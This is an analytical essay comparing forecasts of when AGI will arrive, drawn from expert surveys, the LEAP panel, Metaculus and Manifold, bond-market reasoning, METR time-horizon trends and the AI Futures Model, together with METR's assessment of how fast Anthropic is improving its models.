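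Another possibility is that "occupations" makes people think of physical work, such as plumbing, while "tasks" makes them think of what a computer does. The definition of HLMI covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones, as the commentary *AI Impacts Survey* stresses, but respondents may have read it loosely. Two of the survey's results count against this explanation. Respondents expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, or about 2040, so they did not think that robotics would delay full automation until the next century. AI Impacts also asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Most often they named one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Healthcare, which involves a lot of physical work, came third with 56.

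Those answers fit better with a third explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would take longest to automate. The HLMI group was not asked these questions first. Someone who has just pictured a hard job in detail, quite possibly their own, will easily think of reasons why a machine could not do it. Respondents may also have pictured employers replacing everyone, although both questions said "Think feasibility, not adoption". That instruction may be harder to follow for occupations, because they have licences, unions and customers.

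AI Impacts could separate these effects by asking some people about full automation without the warm-up, and others about HLMI with it. Until someone runs that experiment, the warm-up seems to be the best single explanation for the gap, and the long extrapolation described above may widen it.

Quoting only 2047 therefore leaves out the full-automation answers, which respond to nearly the same question. AI Impacts acknowledged this in 2022, when it called its own HLMI headline biased for omitting them. Pooling the two sets of answers would produce a date in between, but that date would depend on how many people were asked each question.

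### Questions about method and policy

Some surveys ask how AGI might come about, or what to do about it, instead of when it will arrive. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents. About 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely to yield AGI.

This finding is weaker evidence that AGI is far off than people often take it to be. A respondent could reject scaling and still expect AGI within ten years because she expects someone to find the missing idea. It is also unclear which methods count as "current", because developers have kept changing how they train and run their models. Two researchers could look at the same 2026 system and disagree about whether it came from scaling the approaches of early 2025 or from something new.

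*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November 2026 survey on policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The difference may reflect a real change of opinion, and three years of rapid progress would be a good reason for one, but different samples and wordings can easily produce a difference of this kind. The 2026 result is also not direct evidence of when researchers expect AGI, since a researcher may want to slow down because she thinks AGI is close or because she thinks today's systems already do harm.

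### How the choice of respondents moves the answer

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, 14 years earlier than the date researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The choice of respondents explains only part of that difference, because the 2026 group answered more than two years later and AGI is usually an easier milestone than HLMI.

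The answers about risk are easier to compare. The safety leaders' median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answers to similar questions, including one about the next 100 years, were 5% or 10%. People tend to join AI safety because they already think the danger is serious, so surveying the field's leaders partly selects for people who give high estimates.

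Self-selection can also affect surveys of an audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard University event on the subject answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey, which the organisers gave them before the event began. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. The paper lists other differences that may have contributed, including an extra qualification in the question, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers for answers, and the more than two years between the surveys.

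*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's staff expected faster progress in AI than US adults did. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff also thought that by 2030 AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work, while only 5% of US workers thought this about their own jobs. Some of that second gap must come from differences between the jobs, because a software company has more work that AI does well than a hospital or a restaurant. Even so, the staff's answers contrast sharply with those of the researchers surveyed in 2023, who often named computing among the last occupations to be automated.

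Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may know more because they see new models first. They may also be biased towards expecting rapid progress, since they chose to work at companies that are betting on it and may own shares in them. Both explanations are probably true, and the interviews cannot be used to separate them.

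AI Impacts' sample is much broader than any of these groups, which is its main advantage, but it still consists of people who chose AI as a career. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of this kind may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. A higher response rate would not correct this bias, because it comes from who is invited.

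### The 85% who did not reply

Most criticism of AI Impacts' survey concerns who replied. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that a 15% response rate leaves too much room for bias. Researchers who see little danger in AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered the risk questions differently.

Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal or good for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggests a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a later survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. Grace's reply is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection, because surveys with typical response rates may be biased too. A median of 5% among the respondents proves only that about 7% of the people invited would give an answer of 5% or more. How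 well that median represents everyone invited depends on whether the people who didn't reply think like those who did.

She also points out that the invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have based their decision to take part on it. Of those who started, 95% finished, so few left when the questions turned to extinction. She looked separately at respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This group is unlikely to include worried activists, and its median was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents said the subject had been a particular interest.

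This is good evidence that safety campaigners did not create the 5% figure. It is less useful for judging the dates, since a person can be excited about AI, expect it soon and worry very little. The one relevant bias that AI Impacts measured would have made the dates later. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they were less likely to reply, at 84% of the base rate. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date than 2047.

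News coverage has also left out part of what the 5% figure means. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says the headlines of January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question was about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Grace acknowledges that many respondents may have had the second in mind. People also find small probabilities difficult. In another study, respondents who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower. Grace doubts that people would often overstate a tiny probability in this way, arguing that someone who believed the chance was tiny and wanted to enter a whole number would type 0% or 1%, not 5%.

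### Experts in AI, but not in forecasting

Even a representative sample of researchers could be wrong. People who know how to train a model may not know how quickly costs will fall, how much investors will spend or how to express doubt as a probability. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and the survey answers support it. Individual researchers disagree so widely that most of them must be far off, and a minor change in question format doubles the predicted wait for HLMI. The 2023 respondents thought AI would take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and it took about three. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that AI experts had also underestimated progress over the past 18 months.

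Grace calls the answers, including the dates, rough estimates, but gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that they disproved the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. The second is that governments can't avoid guessing, because they have to assume something about the future whether they regulate a technology or leave it alone. She thinks the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide.

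The first argument is strong, because a survey of opinion is the right way to find out what people are worried about. The strength of the second depends on what other forecasts are available. Researchers' guesses may well beat an official's, but an official can also consult forecasters with hundreds of scored predictions, or a repeated panel such as LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs.

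## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and market prices

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. Unlike most surveys, which question a group of people once, LEAP asks the same people new questions about once a month. Most of the questions are worded so that the answers can eventually be checked against events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as finding out what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why.

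The panel began with about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute picked them largely for their standing, whereas AI Impacts invites everyone who has published at certain conferences. The institute also added 60 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in scored forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the US public. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and produced 1.7 million words in the first three waves.

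Surveying the same people again makes it easier to tell a change of opinion from a change of sample. In both 2025 and 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact on society, so the institute could compare each person's two answers.

In the first three waves, the four kinds of expert, including economists and industry staff, gave much the same forecasts. Of the institute's 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individual experts disagreed a great deal, but their profession didn't predict which side they would take. This fits poorly with the interviews by Field and colleagues, in which company researchers expected explosive growth more often than academics did. Only 20 of LEAP's industry members worked at the leading AI companies, which may partly explain the difference.

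### LEAP's forecast of AGI

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
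2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The first condition is demanding because of the word "every". A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but did badly at, say, teaching would not qualify. The second is more lenient than the cost condition for HLMI, and LEAP's definition also leaves out physical work. A model that a company keeps to itself does not count. (A footnote to the same article words the definition differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.)

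Panellists forecast the arrival of such a system indirectly, by giving the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that it existed, and the year in which this would happen if it happened at all. The median expert gave a probability of 80%, as did superforecasters. For the year, the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

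The institute's own heading for this result gives 2050 as the experts' median. Read quickly, that sounds like even odds by 2050. But the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century, and multiplying by 80% puts it back:

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
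| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If it rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the date in the heading. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives about 40% by 2047.

This is only approximate, because multiplying the medians of two answers does not necessarily give the median of the combined forecasts. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of coming this century and, if it does, a 50%, 30% and 70% chance of coming by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' overall chances for 2050 are 30%, 24% and about 67%, with a median of 30%. The problem disappears if the panellists most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest, which is plausible but not certain. Anyone with the individual answers could avoid it by multiplying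 each person's two answers before taking the median.

The forecast also includes the time it takes people to recognise AGI after it arrives. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks her colleagues will argue about it for five years, should answer 2045. Given how people reacted to GPT-6 Astra, a five-year argument is plausible.

Superforecasters used to be much more sceptical than experts. In a 2022 tournament described by Hadshar, who wrote her account with the institute, the superforecasters' median date for an "advanced AI" was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. That system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn an old video game. LEAP's definition differs too much for its dates to be compared with these, but its superforecasters now give slightly earlier dates than its experts.

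The tournament also shows how much a question's wording affects the answers of hobbyist and professional forecasters. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, even though that deadline was 20 years later. The follow-up defined AGI as either cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation.

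LEAP's forecast is seven months old and predates both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. AI was also improving quickly while the survey was open. When it opened, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with 80% success, and the median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The next two waves covered other subjects, and the institute's articles on them, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, give no new date for AGI. Superforecasters' predictions warrant further caution because Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress by more than the experts did.

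### A share of votes reported as a probability

In LEAP's first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cancer treatments by itself. Panellists then estimated what percentage of LEAP's panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The question is easy to misread, and the institute itself misreported the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress.

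A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 95% sure that she will win the election. In the LEAP question, a panellist's predicted share can be higher or lower than the probability she gives to an outcome. For example, a panellist might think rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Her expected share, averaged over both cases, is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, more than double the probability she gives to rapid progress.

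Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed the problem in November 2025, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out its consequences. Titotal distinguished the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the share of the panel that will choose it. The institute had asked for the share, said in a footnote that the question was about the most common answer, and reported the result as the chance of rapid progress. Titotal argued that if the survey's designers could confuse these, many panellists probably did too, especially as the question ran to more than three pages. One superforecaster on the panel said that he had. Even a panellist who read the question correctly had to know how LEAP would score the answer. Under LEAP's rule, which penalises the square of the error, the best answer for the panellist in the example is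 22.5%. It would be 15% if LEAP penalised the size of the error instead.

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the format, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid" progress, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, while a vote by the panel gives a definite answer. It added that asking about the panel limits the influence of a member who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Titotal accepted that scoring was useful and suggested asking for a plain probability as well.

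That seems right, and the panellists would have to give only one more answer. The correction makes the report accurate about what LEAP asked, but it doesn't show which question each panellist had in mind, so the 23% is poor evidence of what experts believe about 2030. The AGI question in the eighth wave also relies on the panel's future opinion, but it is better because panellists give a probability and the institute reports it as one.

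Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot, including robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

### Metaculus and its two questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast, change it at any time and earn a public score when the answer is known. Its two best-known AGI questions date from 2020, and both describe a single system that must pass a list of tests.

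Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, set the easier criteria. The system must pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns in tricky sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) after seeing very few past exams, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

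Barnett (2020) set more demanding criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which human judges try to expose it using text, images and audio. It must also assemble a complicated model car from the instructions when given a suitable robot body, score highly in every subject of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and solve most of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises.

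| Date of reading | Weakly general AI, median | General AI, median | General AI, middle half of the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | – |
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| Between May and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
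| After 10 November 2026 | – | April 2030 | – |

The latest median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of general AI is 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. The median moved more than three years later during 2025 and came back during 2026, leaving it 11 days later than it was in early 2025. Because nearly two years have passed since then, the expected wait has fallen from about five years to less than three and a half.

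The median forecast for the easier question, by contrast, has stayed at 2027 or 2028 for four years, even though the models have improved greatly. Part of the reason may be that the question can't close until someone runs the specified tests under the specified conditions, and no company gains much from showing that its model can play an Atari game from the 1980s. Forecasters may therefore be predicting when someone will run the tests as much as when AI will be able to pass them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains more generally that prediction markets and Metaculus cover few questions of general interest and that their resolution criteria are a constant nuisance.

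Metaculus's 2030 is about 27 years earlier than the 2057 calculated from LEAP. Much of that gap must come from the definitions. The Metaculus tests take hours or days, while LEAP requires a product that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, warns that a system could meet all the Metaculus criteria and still be unable to replace human workers. Metaculus is stricter in one respect, because it requires a robot to build a model car, while LEAP requires nothing physical. The Metaculus forecast is also six months more recent, and people who choose to forecast AI in their spare time are probably more enthusiastic about it than a panel of invited economists and policy specialists.

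Manifold, where people trade with play money, has a market that copies Metaculus's general-AI question and its criteria, so both forecasts use the same definition. The market's expected year is 2036. This is a mean, and a small chance of a very late date makes the mean later, so it would be later than Metaculus's median even if the traders agreed with Metaculus exactly.

The AGI forecasts on Metaculus are not always consistent with each other. In the reading taken between May and October 2026, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. But superintelligence should not arrive before a system that can pass an exam and build a model car. The mismatch probably arises because only 357 people answered the question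 about the 28 months, a superintelligence might have no robot body with which to build the car, and medians do not add up neatly. Still, it is a good reason not to combine these medians into a chronology.

Crowd forecasts do offer speed and a track record. Metaculus forecasts can reflect a new model within days, whereas a survey may take months to publish. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts were made anywhere from hours to years ahead. No one has yet scored a crowd on whether AGI arrives, and forecasters who give a date in the 2040s will wait a long time before an error lowers their score.

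Crowds are also worse than LEAP at giving reasons. Metaculus lets users propose and vote on factors that would bring the date forward or push it back. In late October 2025, one of the most popular factors, with 22 votes, was an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

AI systems may soon make their own forecasts. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody knows how well they do on less traditional questions. He singles out conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened. LEAP's year for AGI answers a question of this kind.

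### What interest rates imply

Bond investors have much more to lose from a bad forecast than Metaculus users do. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) would be high. Rates were low, so either investors did not expect such AI soon or they were making a very large mistake.

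Interest rates should rise whether people expect AI to go very well or very badly. People who expect AI to make them many times richer by 2040 would rather spend now, because an extra dollar then will be worth little to them. A dollar in 2040 is worth nothing to people who expect AI to kill them by then. Both groups save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract the remaining savings. Share prices are harder to interpret, because a boom would raise them while a catastrophe would lower them, and because the company that builds AGI may not be listed.

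A standard textbook formula for the real interest rate, with a term added for the risk of extinction, is

r = ρ + γg + h

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as they get richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

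Nobody is sure of that, so a better test is how much bond yields would rise if investors thought it had some chance of happening. Suppose they see a probability p that within T years AI will make money nearly worthless to its holders, through either abundance or extinction. A bond that pays out after T years is then worth (1 − p) times as much as before, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p) / T. A 90% chance within ten years would raise the yield by 23 percentage points, and a 50% chance within 30 years would raise it by 2.3 points.

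When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, the US government was paying a real rate of about 1.5% on 30-year bonds, so investors as a group did not expect AI to transform everything within ten years. It is much harder to tell whether they gave this an even chance of happening by the 2050s. Real rates on those bonds rose from below zero in 2021 to around 2.5% for much of 2025, a larger change than the 2.3 points in the example. Economists usually attribute such changes to inflation, central banks and government borrowing. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise rates, even if the lenders have no expectations about AGI.

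The formula also assumes that the link between growth and interest rates holds in practice. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supported this assumption with data from many countries, in which higher long-term real rates tended to precede faster growth. But no country in the data grew by 30% a year, so applying the result to transformative AI means extrapolating a long way.

Another assumption is that people who expect AGI would save less. But a worker who thinks AI will take her job in 2035 may well save more so that she has something to live on, and if enough workers do this, they will push interest rates down. The formula leaves this out because it assumes everyone shares equally in growth.

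It is also unclear whose beliefs the rates reflect. Investors who expect AGI soon can bet on it by borrowing at today's long-term rates or selling long-dated bonds, and they make money when other investors come to agree with them. But the market for government debt is too large for a few thousand people in AI with strong opinions to move it far. If most investors have never seriously considered AGI, the rate reflects their inattention. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accept that the market may be wrong, and point out that anyone who thinks so has a chance to profit.

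Interest rates could also be low if AGI arrives early but changes the economy only moderately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050 under LEAP's scenario of rapid AI progress, up from about 2% recently. In the formula above, that adds three percentage points to the interest rate in 2050 and much less to the average over a 30-year bond, so an investor who shared the experts' view would have no reason to demand 20% interest.

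*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, took a more direct approach by examining US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had persuaded investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, that means investors either lowered their expectations of growth or became less worried about extreme outcomes. The reason for the fall is uncertain, because there were few releases to study and other news moves bond prices in the same weeks. The releases also predate the models of 2026.

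## Trend extrapolation and models of automated AI research

A forecaster can measure how fast AI has been improving and extend the trend, rather than rely on dates from people or markets. This makes the assumptions easier to see, though the forecaster still has to choose what to measure and how far the trend must run to reach AGI.

### Time horizons

METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI attempt the same tasks. The AI usually succeeds at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fails at those that take days. METR fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the time people took. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains. The 80% horizon is shorter because the AI is more reliable on short tasks. A three-hour horizon refers to the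 person's time, and the AI may finish in minutes.

METR's May 2026 result for Anthropic's Mythos model was an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. METR could give only a minimum for the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview, because its test collection had too few long tasks.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found that recent growth was faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that revision, puts the new rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

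Suppose a forecaster decides that AGI will have arrived when an AI can do a 2,000-hour task, about a year of full-time work, with 80% success. Starting from 3.1 hours, the horizon has to grow 645 times, which takes 9.3 doublings. She then needs a doubling time:

| Task length required | Doublings | Date, doubling every 4 months | Date, doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
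| 6,000 hours (three working years) | 10.9 | About the end of 2029 | Autumn 2032 |

Tripling the required length delays the date by only six months at the faster rate and eleven at the slower one. The doubling time matters more, and it may not stay constant. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been putting a rising share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and that share cannot rise forever. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A single new method such as this might speed up progress for a few years and then produce little further improvement.

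Growth could also get faster. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect this because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028. This small change in an assumption that nobody can yet test moves that date by a year. The horizon would become infinite in September 2029. An infinite horizon makes sense because a system that can carry on a project indefinitely has no longest task.

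No particular horizon length is known to correspond to AGI, partly because an AI's horizon depends heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's collection, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or almost a year and a half of progress at the faster rate. Long projects also usually involve several people, so the time one person would need is a somewhat artificial measure of them. And a year-long programming task doesn't test whether the same system can teach a class or run a hospital department.

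### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses time horizons more narrowly, to estimate when AI will automate AI research and how the pace of progress will then change. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) links these two questions in one simulation.

The model's main variable is effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of the training methods. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two AI models as the extra computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer one. If a company doubles its computing power and finds methods that need half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold.

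As effective compute grows, AI does more of the programming in AI research. The simulation eventually reaches the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Researchers can then build experiments with very little effort, but somebody still has to decide which ones are worth running and what the results mean. The project calls this ability research taste. AI's research taste also improves with effective compute, until AI systems are better at it than the best people and the company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

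Better AI writes more code and chooses better experiments, which leads to more efficient methods. These raise effective compute, which makes the AI better still. Experiments need computing power and improvements get harder to find, which slows this feedback in the simulation. In August 2026 the project also began to account for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training method. This change made very rapid progress less likely in the simulation.

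Time horizons originally determined the estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this approach had "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would steepen. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

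They therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue, which grows as customers find the systems more useful. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus 1 and assume that this difference doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The difference then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

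The weak point is the current uplift, because estimates of it differ by a factor of three or more. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from spring 2026, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study of working programmers, but METR (2026) considers this a likely lower bound, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, the Automated Coder is forecast for May 2029 with a current uplift of 1.2 and for September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

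The methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent methods, because these three set only the requirement for the Automated Coder and share the rest of the simulation.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Uplift describes how fast people work. In August 2026 METR began investigating a different question at Anthropic, how fast the models get better. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice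 as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

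The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a method that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that have not taken all the same tests. An analyst then fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, and divides the second slope by the first. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the slopes as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterward. METR's ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

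That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the analysis understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. A slow period before October 2025 could also make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration.

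The unreleased internal models that followed Mythos stayed on the steeper trend line, which is hard to explain as a one-off and is a reason to take the change seriously. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

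Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions include the reasons for ruling out training compute and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. The published index alone would support a much vaguer conclusion, such as "faster than before, possibly a lot faster". The claims of doubled progress and an 80% share for AI rest largely on METR's judgement. METR has, however, criticised Anthropic in the past. In May, for example, METR (2026) said that a staff survey in Anthropic's previous risk report was too small and too coarse for readers to learn much about the level of risk.

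### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic publishes several measures of automation, which suggest very different speeds. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Contributors were also merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. METR staff member Thomas Kwa argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implied an uplift of more than 2x for individual researchers from coding agents alone. The uplift is far less than eightfold because people write more code, including less valuable code, when writing it takes less effort.

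Using a broader measure that covers research and development as a whole, Anthropic estimated that AI completed 26% of the work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so if AI takes over the easiest quarter of the work first, the next quarter may take longer to automate.

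In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

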